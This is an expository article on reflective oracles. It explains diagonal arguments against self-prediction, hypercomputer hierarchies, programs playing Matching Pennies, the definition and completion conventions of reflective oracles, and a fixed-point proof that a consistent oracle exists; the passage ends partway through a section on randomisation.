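# Reflective oracles and agents that can reason about their own evaluation

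## Why unlimited computing power does not let a machine predict itself

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device in the theory of computation that answers questions about how likely a given program is to output 1. Its answers remain correct even for programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced the idea in *Reflective Oracles* to fill a gap in the theory of rational choice. That theory usually assumes an ideal reasoner that may not know which of several possible worlds is the real one, but can work out exactly what each available action would cause in any of them.

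No real person or machine meets this assumption, partly because time and memory are limited. Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out that the assumption is problematic even with unlimited computing power, because the world may contain other equally capable reasoners, each trying to predict what the others will do. The problem stems from a fact about programs that logicians established in the 1930s.

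### The evaluation problem

A program here means a finite text of instructions that a computer carries out step by step, with as much time and memory as it needs. The program either stops with an output or runs forever. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) set out the standard mathematical model of such a computer, the Turing machine.

A randomised program can toss coins. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) models it as a Turing machine with one extra tape of random bits. Each output has a probability. If the program tosses two coins and outputs 1 only when both land heads, it outputs 1 with probability 1/4. The probabilities can add up to less than one, because some sequences of tosses may make the program run forever.

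The evaluation problem is to determine a program's output from its text. For a deterministic program, the answer is 0 or 1. For a randomised program, the problem is to determine whether the probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold *p*. The two-coin program outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so the right answer for *p* = 0.3 is "below". If *p* is exactly 1/4, either answer is acceptable.

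Running a deterministic program reveals its output if the program stops. If it never stops, running it yields no answer, and an observer has no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. A useful evaluator must therefore always stop and give an answer, and that answer must be right whenever the program outputs 0 or 1. No program can meet both conditions, even though any answer is acceptable for programs that run forever.

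### The program that does the opposite

Suppose a program *E* always stops and, given the text of any program that stops with output 0 or 1, correctly predicts that output. Then a programmer could write another program, *D*, that obtains its own text, runs *E* on it, and outputs the opposite of whatever *E* returns. Because *E* always stops, *D* does too, so *E* must predict *D*'s output correctly. But *D* outputs the opposite of that prediction, so no such *E* can exist.

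Arguments like this are called diagonal arguments, and a section of Turing's paper applies one to computing machines. The argument doesn't depend on how long *E* takes. Whether *E* needs a microsecond or a billion years, *D*'s result is still the reverse of *E*'s answer, so a faster computer doesn't help.

If *E* uses the naive method of running the program, then *D* runs *D*, which runs *D*, and so on without end. *D* never outputs anything, so there is no contradiction, but *E* fails in the other way, by never returning an answer.

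Coin tosses inside the program do not change the outcome. Let *R* be a program that queries an evaluator on whether *R* outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2, and then does the less likely thing. If the answer is always "above", *R* always outputs 0, and the true probability is zero. If the answer is always "below", *R* always outputs 1. Any fixed answer is false. (Reflective oracles get out of this by letting the answer itself vary at random.)

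The step most likely to arouse suspicion is the one where *D* "gets hold of its own text". A text that contains a full copy of itself, plus some further instructions, sounds impossible, and if it were, the whole argument would collapse. But a text need not contain a copy of itself. It only has to contain a recipe for building one. In English:

> Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

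Anyone who follows the instruction ends up writing out the instruction, complete.

The same trick lets a program write out its own text and then do any further task with it. Let *F* be whatever a programmer wants done to a program's text (for *D*, this is "run *E* on it and output the opposite"). For any program text *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the program "run *x* with *x* as its input". Now let *q* be the program that takes an input *x*, writes out the text of *s*(*x*), and applies *F* to that text. Then *s*(*q*) runs *q* with *q* as its input, so it writes out the text of *s*(*q*), which is its own text, and applies *F* to it.

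This is the central idea of the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The construction only requires copying text and inserting one text into another, so a programming language could rule it out only by giving up abilities that every general-purpose language has. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the theorem also yields pairs of programs that each have the other's source code. *D* is therefore an ordinary program that an evaluator has to handle.

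### Stronger machines, same problem

Something stronger than a program might be able to do what no program can. Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, submitted in 1938, introduced machines with access to an oracle, a device that a program can query in one step and that need not be computable. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which outputs whether any given ordinary program eventually stops.

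A machine with such a device is a hypercomputer. *Hypercomputer*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the word for any imaginary machine that can settle questions no finite computer could, and calls it "exceptionally unlikely" that the physical universe contains one. People study hypercomputers anyway, to find out which difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power.

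A halting oracle solves the evaluation problem for ordinary programs. When a program is deterministic, the evaluator first uses the oracle to check whether the program halts. If it does, the evaluator runs it and reports the output. Otherwise, the evaluator may report anything.

Randomised programs need one more step. To test whether the probability of output 1 exceeds *p*, a search program tries every finite sequence of coin tosses, adds up the probabilities of those that lead to output 1, and stops once the total exceeds *p*. The oracle then determines whether the search stops. For the two-coin program and *p* = 0.2, the search finds heads-heads, reaches a total of 0.25 and stops, so the probability is above 0.2. With *p* = 0.3, the search never stops, and the oracle's answer shows that the probability is at most 0.3.

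The program *D* no longer produces a contradiction, because *D* is an ordinary program and cannot contain an evaluator that relies on a halting oracle. But a program with a halting oracle can contain such an evaluator, and the halting oracle covers only ordinary programs. Suppose some program with a halting oracle could evaluate all programs with a halting oracle. A new version of *D*, equipped with the oracle, could then run this evaluator on its own text and reverse the answer, which produces the same contradiction as before.

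Deciding whether programs that use the first halting oracle will halt requires a second, stronger oracle, which Arbital calls level 2. Programs that use level 2 require level 3, and so on. Logicians call each step the Turing jump. Combining all these levels into one oracle doesn't help, because one of the programs that consult the combined oracle will be the new *D*.

Some functions that ordinary programs cannot compute are still limit computable, and this intermediate class matters a good deal for reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues call a function *f* estimable if some program φ takes *x* and a whole number *k* and returns a value within 1/*k* of *f*(*x*), so the user can choose the accuracy in advance. They call a function limit computable if φ(*x*, *k*) only has to converge to *f*(*x*) as *k* grows. The approximations eventually get as close as the user wants, but the user may have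 no way to know when they have.

Whether a program halts is a simple example of a limit computable question. Take a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. After *k* steps, guess "it stops" if the program has already stopped, and "it never stops" otherwise. If there is such a number, the guess changes once and is right from then on. If there is none, the guess is right from the start. The guesses settle on the right answer in both cases, as limit computability requires. But while the program is still running, "it never stops" may be the final answer or may change later.

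In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers a predictor in the tradition of Ray Solomonoff, who proposed forecasting the next bit of a sequence by averaging over every source that a program can approximate from below, giving more weight to sources with short descriptions. In general, this predictor's probabilities for the next bit are only limit computable, meaning that a program can converge on them but cannot compute them. The predictor is therefore more powerful than the programs it learns about, so it cannot treat itself as one of its sources.

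Suppose the predictor and the sources it predicts can all use a deterministic oracle *A*, whose answers are fixed. The best predictor for these sources is then limit computable relative to *A*, but not computable with *A*. The Turing jump of *A* is enough to compute that predictor, but allowing sources to use the jump enlarges the class, and the jump cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class. Kusum's statement covers every deterministic oracle, so no choice of *A* avoids this problem.

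The hierarchy of oracles cannot describe two agents on the same level that can each predict the other directly. It can describe unequal pairs, such as Arbital's example of one agent with a strong hypercomputer and a weak proof system, and another with a weak hypercomputer and a strong proof system. The first agent can predict the second directly, but the second can only prove things about the first.

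### Two players who know each other's code

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code.

Let *a* be the first player's choice and *b* the second's, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the first player predicts correctly and plays to win, then *a* = *b*. If the second player does the same, then *b* = 1 − *a*. Together, these give *a* = 1 − *a*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. This is the same contradiction as with the program *D*, but split across two machines, neither of which was designed to produce it. The second player chooses the opposite of the first player's choice simply to win a dollar.

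Each player might try to run the other's code, but the first player's run of the second includes the second's run of the first, and the nesting never ends. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley will expect Vizzini to think. A player could stop the simulation after, say, ten layers and use a guess at the deepest layer, but an opponent that ran eleven layers would beat it.

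*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) makes this last point precise for a repeated version of the game, in which both players see after every round whether their choices matched. The paper first allows only strategies that can be carried out by a program that always halts. Suppose the player who wants to differ picks such a program, perhaps at random. The copying player can write down a finite list of programs that almost certainly includes one equivalent to the opponent's. It starts by imitating the first program on the list and moves to the next one after each mistake. After finitely many mistakes it reaches a program that matches the opponent's, provided the list includes one, and wins every round from then on.

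The player who wants to differ can use the same method with the outputs reversed. So whichever program is fixed first, another program beats it almost all the time, and no pair of strategies is stable. But if strategies may include programs that run forever, with an endless run counting as a 0, the copying player has a winning strategy. It can copy an endless run by running forever too, while the other player can't reverse one without knowing that the run never stops, which would require solving the halting problem.

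Brand and Dowe trace this puzzle to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used a predictor and an avoider to argue that humans are innately unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson replied with a refutation that depends on the halting problem, although they never mentioned Turing machines.

Economists encountered this difficulty when they asked what "perfectly rational" could mean. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined two machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before playing a game. A universal machine, one that can run any program it receives, can then predict its opponent. But it cannot, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

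Deterministic machines cannot always predict one another, however powerful their hardware. Fallenstein and colleagues add that giving each player a halting oracle would not help either. The oracle would let a player predict an ordinary program, but the player's opponent would now be a program with an oracle. However, the argument requires every prediction to be a definite 0 or 1, and classical game theory had long since dropped that requirement for players' moves by allowing them to randomise.

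Each evaluator that worked was at least one level above the programs it evaluated. Reasoners that are equals would instead need a single class of machines, all with access to the same device, in which any member can find out how every member, including itself, will behave.

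## What a reflective oracle is

Fallenstein and colleagues obtain such a class by giving every randomised program access to the same oracle, *O*. Each program, called an oracle machine, can toss a coin that lands heads with any rational probability, and can query *O* about any oracle machine, including itself. The oracle returns 0 or 1, and its answer may be random, unlike that of a halting oracle.

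### The definition

A query consists of a machine *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. For now, suppose that *M* stops with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

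If *M* outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*, the oracle may always answer 0, always answer 1, or choose at random with any odds. An answer of 1 therefore means that the probability is at least *p*, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most *p*. Both are true when the probability equals *p*, so a random answer is still correct.

Both conditions concern what *M* does when it runs with *O* itself. The two-coin program outputs 1 with probability 1/4 whatever the oracle does, so the conditions determine the oracle's answers about it. But if *M* queries *O*, its behaviour depends on the same answers that the conditions govern.

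The definition is therefore a test of consistency and gives no method for finding the answers. For every query, an oracle has some probability of answering 1. Together, these probabilities determine how each machine behaves when it calls the oracle, and the oracle is reflective if its answers are correct for that behaviour. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle exists.

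One number per query is enough to describe the oracle because calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query. Repeated calls are like tosses of the same biased coin, so a query that returns 1 once may not return 1 again.

### Four machines that query themselves

The easiest way to understand the definition is to look for a machine that would make it inconsistent. Suppose a machine makes a particular query about itself, and let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine's probability of outputting 1 is then a function of *x*, and the two conditions determine which values of *x* are possible.

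The contrarian program *R* from the previous section queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, then *R* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. Any fixed answer about *R* is false, so *x* can't be 0 or 1 and the oracle must answer at random. The definition permits this only if 1 − *x* equals 1/2, so *x* = 1/2. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

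The contrarian still reverses each answer it receives. This no longer produces a contradiction, because the answer is a claim about a probability, which a single output can't refute. The oracle's random answers make the contrarian's output probability exactly equal to the threshold, where both answers are correct.

The oracle answers randomly only at that threshold. Since the contrarian outputs 1 with probability 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1 at a threshold of 0.49 and always answer 0 at 0.51. Any other program can therefore use the oracle to determine the contrarian's output probability almost exactly, but not to confirm that it is exactly 1/2.

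A second contrarian machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 0.3, and again outputs the opposite of the answer. A fair coin toss no longer works, because with *x* = 1/2 the machine would output 1 with probability 0.5, which is above 0.3, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Both fixed answers are wrong here too, so the machine must output 1 with probability 1 − *x* = 0.3, which means the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

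In general, a contrarian with threshold *p* outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*, so it acts like a biased coin even though it makes no random choices of its own.

A programmer might also try to exploit the oracle's randomness. If the oracle answers at random, two calls with the same query will sometimes disagree, and a machine can detect this. Suppose a third machine queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 1/2. If the answers agree, it outputs the opposite answer, and if they disagree, it outputs 0.

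This machine outputs 1 only when both answers are 0. Because the calls are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *x*)². If this is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, which makes the probability 0. If it is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, which makes the probability 1. Both cases are contradictions, so (1 − *x*)² = 1/2, and *x* = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2, as the first contrarian did, but the oracle answers 1 with a different probability.

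The solution depends on the two calls being independent. If the oracle stored its first answer and repeated it, the machine would output 1 with probability 1 − *x*, and the solution would be *x* = 1/2. With independent calls, *x* = 1/2 would give an output probability of only 1/4, and the oracle would be wrong to answer 1 at all. The example also shows that the oracle's probabilities can be irrational even though the machine uses only rational numbers.

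More queries don't help the programmer. If a machine queries itself ten times and outputs 1 only if every answer is 0, then (1 − *x*)¹⁰ must equal 1/2, so *x* is about 0.067. With a hundred queries, *x* is about 0.007. The oracle then answers 0 almost every time, but it answers 1 just often enough to keep the machine's output probability at the threshold. The attempts fail because the output probability changes continuously as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so it can't cross the threshold without equaling it at some *x*.

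The fourth machine queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the answer it receives, so it outputs 1 with probability *x*. Three values of *x* are consistent. If *x* = 1, the machine always outputs 1, and the oracle is right to answer 1. The same reasoning applies to 0 if *x* = 0. If *x* = 1/2, the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. No other value works. With *x* = 0.4, for example, the machine would output 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time.

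Fallenstein and colleagues describe the contrarian as a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). The fourth machine corresponds to "this sentence is true", which could be either true or false without contradiction. The definition does not determine which of the three values *x* takes.

There are therefore many reflective oracles. One may answer with certainty that the fourth machine outputs 1, while another answers with certainty that it outputs 0. Both are right, because the same program behaves differently with each oracle. Fixing the oracle also fixes the machine's output probability. Because there are many reflective oracles, a theorem that *every* one has a certain property can be much stronger than a theorem that *some* one does.

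### Machines that may never stop

The machines discussed so far all stop with probability 1. This restriction is awkward because nobody can tell in general which programs meet it. The forum post *Multibit reflective oracles* proposed a broader definition because an earlier version gave useful answers only about machines that stop with probability 1 no matter how the oracle behaves.

Applying the two conditions to all machines would not work. For example, a machine *L* could query the oracle about whether *L* itself outputs 1 with probability above or below 1/2. *L* repeats the query until the answer is 0, then outputs 1 and stops.

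If *x* is less than 1, a 0 eventually arrives with probability 1, so *L* outputs 1 with probability 1 and the oracle should always answer 1, which contradicts *x* being less than 1. But if the oracle always answers 1, *L* runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0, so the second condition requires the oracle to answer 0. No value of *x* is consistent, because the output probability no longer changes smoothly. It is 1 for every *x* below 1 and drops to 0 at *x* = 1, so it never equals 1/2.

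Fallenstein and colleagues solve this problem by weakening the second condition. The oracle must answer 0 only if *M* has a probability below *p* of doing anything other than outputting 0, and running forever counts as doing something else. For machines that output only 0 or 1, if they stop at all, the two conditions become:

- P(*M* outputs 1) > *p* implies that the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
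- P(*M* outputs 0) > 1 − *p* implies that the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

If *M* stops with probability 1, these are the same conditions as before, since the two output probabilities then add up to 1. For *L*, the value *x* = 1 is now consistent because the machine runs forever and outputs neither 0 nor 1, so neither inequality applies.

*Multibit reflective oracles* shows that an oracle cannot also report whether a machine stops, using the familiar argument that a machine could query whether it runs forever and then do so only if the answer was no. Random answers do not avoid the contradiction. Suppose *L* keeps querying whether it *stops* with probability above or below 1/2, and stops once it receives a "below". Its probability of stopping makes the same jump, from 1 if the oracle has any chance of answering "below" to 0 if it has none, so no answer is consistent.

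### Completion

Suppose a machine *G* outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The first inequality requires the oracle to answer 1 at every threshold *p* below 0.4. The second requires it to answer 0 whenever 0.3 is greater than 1 − *p*, which means at every threshold above 0.7. Neither inequality applies between 0.4 and 0.7, and the width of that gap, 0.3, is the probability that *G* runs forever.

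The simplest way to fill the gap is to choose a single number *q* between 0.4 and 0.7. The oracle answers 1 at thresholds below *q* and 0 at thresholds above it, and it may randomise at *q* itself. These are the answers it would give about an ordinary machine that always stops and outputs 1 with probability *q*. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs:

- With *q* = 0.4, all of it goes to output 0.
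- With *q* = 0.7, all of it goes to output 1.
- With *q* = 0.55, each output receives half.

This rule for distributing the missing probability is the completion. It never lowers the probability of any output the machine produces, so for any *q*, output 1 has probability at least 0.4 and output 0 has probability at least 0.3.

The choice of *q* is arbitrary because an endless run of *G* has no output for the completion to estimate. Wyeth and colleagues point out that two programs with identical output probabilities can have different completions, because the oracle assigns *q* to the program text. For a program that never stops and never queries the oracle, any *q* from 0 to 1 occurs in some reflective oracle. Reflective oracles can therefore differ on *q* as well as on the fourth machine.

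Although the completion is arbitrary, a real program can act it out. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, describe how to turn a machine that may run forever into one that stops with probability 1. Applied to *G*, the new machine works as follows:

1. Start with the threshold 0.5.
2. Query the oracle about *G* at the current threshold.
3. Toss a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
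4. On tails, raise the threshold if the answer was 1 and lower it if the answer was 0. The first change is 0.25, and each later change is half the size of the one before. Return to step 2.

With *q* = 0.55, the first five thresholds are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125, and the answers are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which are the first five binary digits of *q*. The machine stops at the first threshold with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4, and so on. It therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/32 plus smaller terms, for a total of exactly 0.55. An endless run of tails has probability 0, so the new machine stops with probability 1, and it never has to run *G*.

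### Machines with inputs and longer outputs

Theories of prediction usually deal with long sequences rather than a single digit, so *Multibit reflective oracles* used queries about whether a machine's output begins with a given string of digits with probability above *p*. If the machine stopped producing digits partway through, the oracle answered as if more digits followed, with arbitrary probabilities.

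A later post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, describes a simpler arrangement in which the machine takes all the digits so far as input and outputs only the next one. A query contains a machine, an input and a threshold, and the oracle's answer concerns the probability of the next digit given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any longer string. For example, the probability that a sequence begins 1, 0, 1 is the probability of a 1 at the start, times the probability of a 0 after 1, times the probability of a 1 after 1, 0.

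The later papers use this form. The conditions are the same but apply separately to each input, so the same machine can have one completion after the digits 1, 0 and a different one after 1, 1.

### Two conventions for the gap

Leike and colleagues require only the two inequalities. Under their 2016 convention, the oracle may give any answers inside the gap, such as 0 at one threshold, 1 at a higher one, and a coin toss at a third. Wyeth and colleagues require a single crossover value *q* for each machine and input, as in the account of completion above. They call an oracle that meets this requirement a step reflective oracle, since a graph of its answers against the threshold has one step, from 1 down to 0.

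The following table compares two oracles' answers about *G*. Both satisfy the 2016 convention, but only the first is a step oracle.

| Threshold | Step oracle with *q* = 0.5 | Oracle with free answers in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| From 0.4 to just below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| From just above 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

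The second oracle has no single crossover. If the procedure with the moving threshold receives a 1 at 0.5, its later thresholds approach 0.6, and if it receives a 0, they approach 0.4. The two cases are equally likely, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6.

Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as an average of this kind. This average is a valid probability, but it depends on the search as well as the oracle. A search that started at 0.45 would receive a 0 there and always converge to 0.4. With a step oracle, every such search converges to the same *q*, so no average is needed.

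Wyeth and colleagues credit the step convention to Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, whose existence proof does follow it. The proof assigns each machine a single value and makes the oracle's answers agree with that value. But for machines that may not stop, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano state only the two inequalities as conditions, and these don't constrain the oracle's answers in the gap. *Multibit reflective oracles* included the stricter requirement in its definition of an oracle, which consists of the answer probabilities and the completed distribution that they must match.

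The choice of convention makes no difference for a machine that outputs 0 or 1 and stops with probability 1, because the gap is zero and *q* must equal the machine's probability of outputting 1. All four machines that query themselves once or twice therefore have the same solutions under both conventions.

For other machines, every step oracle satisfies the two inequalities, so anything that holds for all oracles under the 2016 convention holds for step oracles. The reverse doesn't follow, as the second oracle in the table shows. Wyeth and colleagues say the looser convention slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

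The stricter convention matters when a machine has more than two possible outputs. Suppose a machine outputs *a* with probability 0.2, *b* with probability 0.3 and *c* with probability 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.4. Each output has its own gap, which extends 0.4 above its real probability. If the oracle could fill the three gaps independently, it might behave as if the probabilities were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. These add up to 1.8, so they don't describe any possible machine.

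With only two outputs, this problem is easy to avoid because the completed probability of 0 is one minus that of 1. For larger sets of outputs, Wyeth and colleagues give each output its own crossover value and require the values to add up to 1. In the example, the oracle could use 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but not 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5.

Kusum works only with sequences of 0s and 1s, where either convention is available, and uses the step convention. When an agent chooses among three or more actions, requiring the values to add up to 1 ensures that the oracle's answers always form a probability distribution over those actions. If a program that should choose an action outputs something else, Wyeth and colleagues treat this as a failure to stop, and the completion also divides that probability among the permitted actions.

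## Why a consistent oracle exists

The four machines in the previous section queried the oracle only about themselves, so each led to an equation with one unknown. But a machine can also query the oracle about other machines, which may query it about still others, including the first. Changing one answer can then change the behavior of many machines, and so the correct answers about them. With infinitely many queries connected like this, it isn't obvious that a consistent set of answers exists.

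### Two machines that depend on each other

The difficulty already appears with two machines. *M*₁ queries the oracle about *M*₂ at threshold 1/2 and outputs the answer. *M*₂ queries the oracle about *M*₁ at the same threshold and outputs the opposite. Let *x*₁ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 about *M*₁, and *x*₂ the probability that it answers 1 about *M*₂. Then *M*₁ outputs 1 with probability *x*₂, and *M*₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*₁.

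Suppose *x*₁ is above 1/2. Then *M*₂ outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 0 about it, and *x*₂ = 0. *M*₁ repeats that answer and always outputs 0, so *x*₁ must also be 0, which contradicts the assumption.

If *x*₁ is below 1/2, then *M*₂ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so *x*₂ = 1. *M*₁ then always outputs 1, which requires *x*₁ = 1, another contradiction.

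Only *x*₁ = 1/2 remains. The oracle may answer randomly about *M*₁ only if *M*₁ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so *x*₂ must also be 1/2. *M*₂ then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 too, and all the answers are correct. This matches the classical solution of Matching Pennies, in which each player tosses a fair coin.

One could try to find this solution by starting with arbitrary answers and correcting them repeatedly. The table shows what happens if every answer is either 0 or 1.

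| Answers about *M*₁ and *M*₂ | Outputs of *M*₁ and *M*₂ | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last correction leads back to the first row, so the process repeats forever. A general proof that a consistent set of answers exists therefore cannot depend on reaching one by corrections.

### Two lists of numbers

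Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle with a pair of functions:

- query(*M*, *p*) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 when a machine queries it about *M* at threshold *p*.
- eval(*M*) is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that *M* outputs 1.

The oracle's answers already determine how every machine behaves, but the proof still treats the values of eval as separate unknowns and connects them to query with rules that each cover a single step of computation. It does so because a machine's output probability can depend on a run of any length, with any number of queries, and can jump when an answer probability changes only slightly, as with the machine *L* in the previous section.

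These rules work only if the description of a machine includes the current contents of its tapes. A machine that has run for one step then counts as a new machine, with its own value of eval.

A query/eval pair is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for each combination of machine and threshold and one for each machine. If the list had two entries, the possible lists would form a square. Three entries would give a cube, and the full list gives a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Each point in this cube is a candidate pair, and most are inconsistent.

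### The rules for one step

The proof next defines what counts as a correction of a candidate. Let (query, eval) be the candidate and (query′, eval′) a possible correction. The rule for eval′(*M*) depends on the first thing that *M* does:

- **Deterministic step:** if *M* becomes *N*, then eval′(*M*) = eval(*N*).
- **Coin toss:** if *M* becomes *N* with probability *r* and *N*′ otherwise, then eval′(*M*) = *r* · eval(*N*) + (1 − *r*) · eval(*N*′).
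- **Halt:** eval′(*M*) is 1 if the output is 1, and 0 if the output is 0. For any other output, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- **Oracle call:** suppose *M* queries the oracle about a machine *K* at threshold *p*, and becomes *N* if the answer is 1 and *N*′ if it is 0. Then eval′(*M*) = *q* · eval(*N*) + (1 − *q*) · eval(*N*′), where *q* = query(*K*, *p*).

An oracle call therefore works like a toss of a coin whose bias is itself one of the unknowns.

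The rule sets query′(*M*, *p*) to 1 if eval(*M*) is greater than *p* and to 0 if eval(*M*) is less than *p*. If the two are equal, query′(*M*, *p*) can be any number from 0 to 1.

A candidate can have many corrections because some entries can take any value. Let *f* map each candidate to the set of its corrections. A fixed point of *f* is a candidate that is one of its own corrections, so it already satisfies every rule.

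For the two machines above, the rules give the same equations as before. *M*₁ queries the oracle about *M*₂, then halts and outputs the answer, so at a fixed point eval(*M*₁) = query(*M*₂, 1/2). Similarly, eval(*M*₂) = 1 − query(*M*₁, 1/2).

### From single steps to whole runs

The rules cover one step at a time, but a reflective oracle has to be right about complete runs. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use induction on the number of steps, *T*, to show that at a fixed point, eval(*M*) is at least the probability that *M* outputs 1 within *T* steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within *T* steps.

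For *T* = 0, no machine has produced any output, so the claim is that eval(*M*) lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose the claim holds for some *T*, and *M* starts by tossing a coin that leads to *N* or *N*′. The probability that *M* outputs 1 within *T* + 1 steps is a weighted average of the probabilities that *N* and *N*′ do so within *T* steps. Those probabilities are at most eval(*N*) and eval(*N*′), and eval(*M*) is the same weighted average of these values, so the lower bound holds for *T* + 1. The same reasoning gives the upper bound and covers the other kinds of step. For oracle calls, it requires the calls to be independent, since otherwise an early answer could affect later ones.

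As *T* grows, the bounds become:

P(*M* outputs 1) ≤ eval(*M*) ≤ 1 − P(*M* outputs 0)

If *M* outputs 0 or 1 and stops with probability 1, the two ends are equal, and eval(*M*) is the true output probability. Otherwise, eval(*M*) is the crossover value *q* from the previous section, and *q* determines the completion. The rule for query then makes the oracle's answers agree with eval, so every fixed point is a reflective oracle.

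The machine *L*, which repeats a query about itself until the answer is 0 and then outputs 1, shows how this works for endless runs. If *x* is the probability of answer 1, the rules require

eval(*L*) = (1 − *x*) · 1 + *x* · eval(*L*).

The previous section showed that only *x* = 1 is consistent. At *x* = 1, the equation becomes eval(*L*) = eval(*L*), which any number satisfies. Every value from 1/2 to 1 is compatible with an answer of 1. The equation changes smoothly with *x*, although *L*'s true output probability does not.

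### The fixed-point theorem

It remains to show that *f* has a fixed point. The best-known fixed-point theorem is Brouwer's, which implies that any continuous function from a square or a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. Kakutani's theorem extends this to functions that map each point to a set, and game theorists commonly use it to prove that games have equilibria. The proof for oracles needs an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

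Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, gives the theorem in full. It applies to spaces of a broad type called locally convex topological vector spaces, which includes the space of infinite lists of real numbers. A set-valued function *f* on a region of such a space has a fixed point if three conditions hold:

1. The region is non-empty, convex and compact.
2. *f* maps each point of the region to a non-empty, convex and compact subset of it.
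3. The graph of *f* is closed.

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its points. The infinite cube is convex because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 also lie between 0 and 1. For this cube, compactness means that every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the cube, which Tychonoff's theorem guarantees. A sequence of lists converges if each entry converges, even if some entries take much longer than others.

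The second condition holds because each rule either determines an entry exactly or lets it take any value from 0 to 1. A correction therefore always exists. A weighted average of two corrections of the same candidate is also a correction, since the determined entries are the same in both and the others can take any value from 0 to 1. For the same reason, if a sequence of corrections of one candidate converges, its limit is also a correction. The set of corrections is therefore closed, and it is compact because it lies in a compact region.

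The third condition is that the graph is closed. This means whenever a sequence of candidates converges, and a sequence with one correction of each candidate also converges, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit candidate.

The rules for eval use only addition and multiplication, so they still hold in the limit. For query, suppose eval(*M*) is greater than *p* in the limit candidate. Then it is greater than *p* in every candidate from some point in the sequence onwards. Every correction from that point has query′(*M*, *p*) = 1, so their limit does too, as the rule requires. The case below *p* is the same with 0 in place of 1. If eval(*M*) equals *p* in the limit, the rule allows any value of query′(*M*, *p*).

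This argument checks only sequences, which is enough if the space has a suitable measure of distance. Cole Wyeth raised this point as a "nitpick" in a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles*, and noted that the space has such a measure because its lists have only countably many entries. Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their version of the proof, which also covers machines with more than two outputs. For those machines, eval(*M*) is a probability distribution, and convexity still holds because an average of distributions is also a distribution.

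### Why the oracle must be able to randomise

The contrarian *R* shows how the proof uses randomness. *R* queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let *x* again be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The correct answer is 1 if *x* is below 1/2 and 0 if *x* is above 1/2. If *x* is exactly 1/2, any mixture of the two answers is correct.

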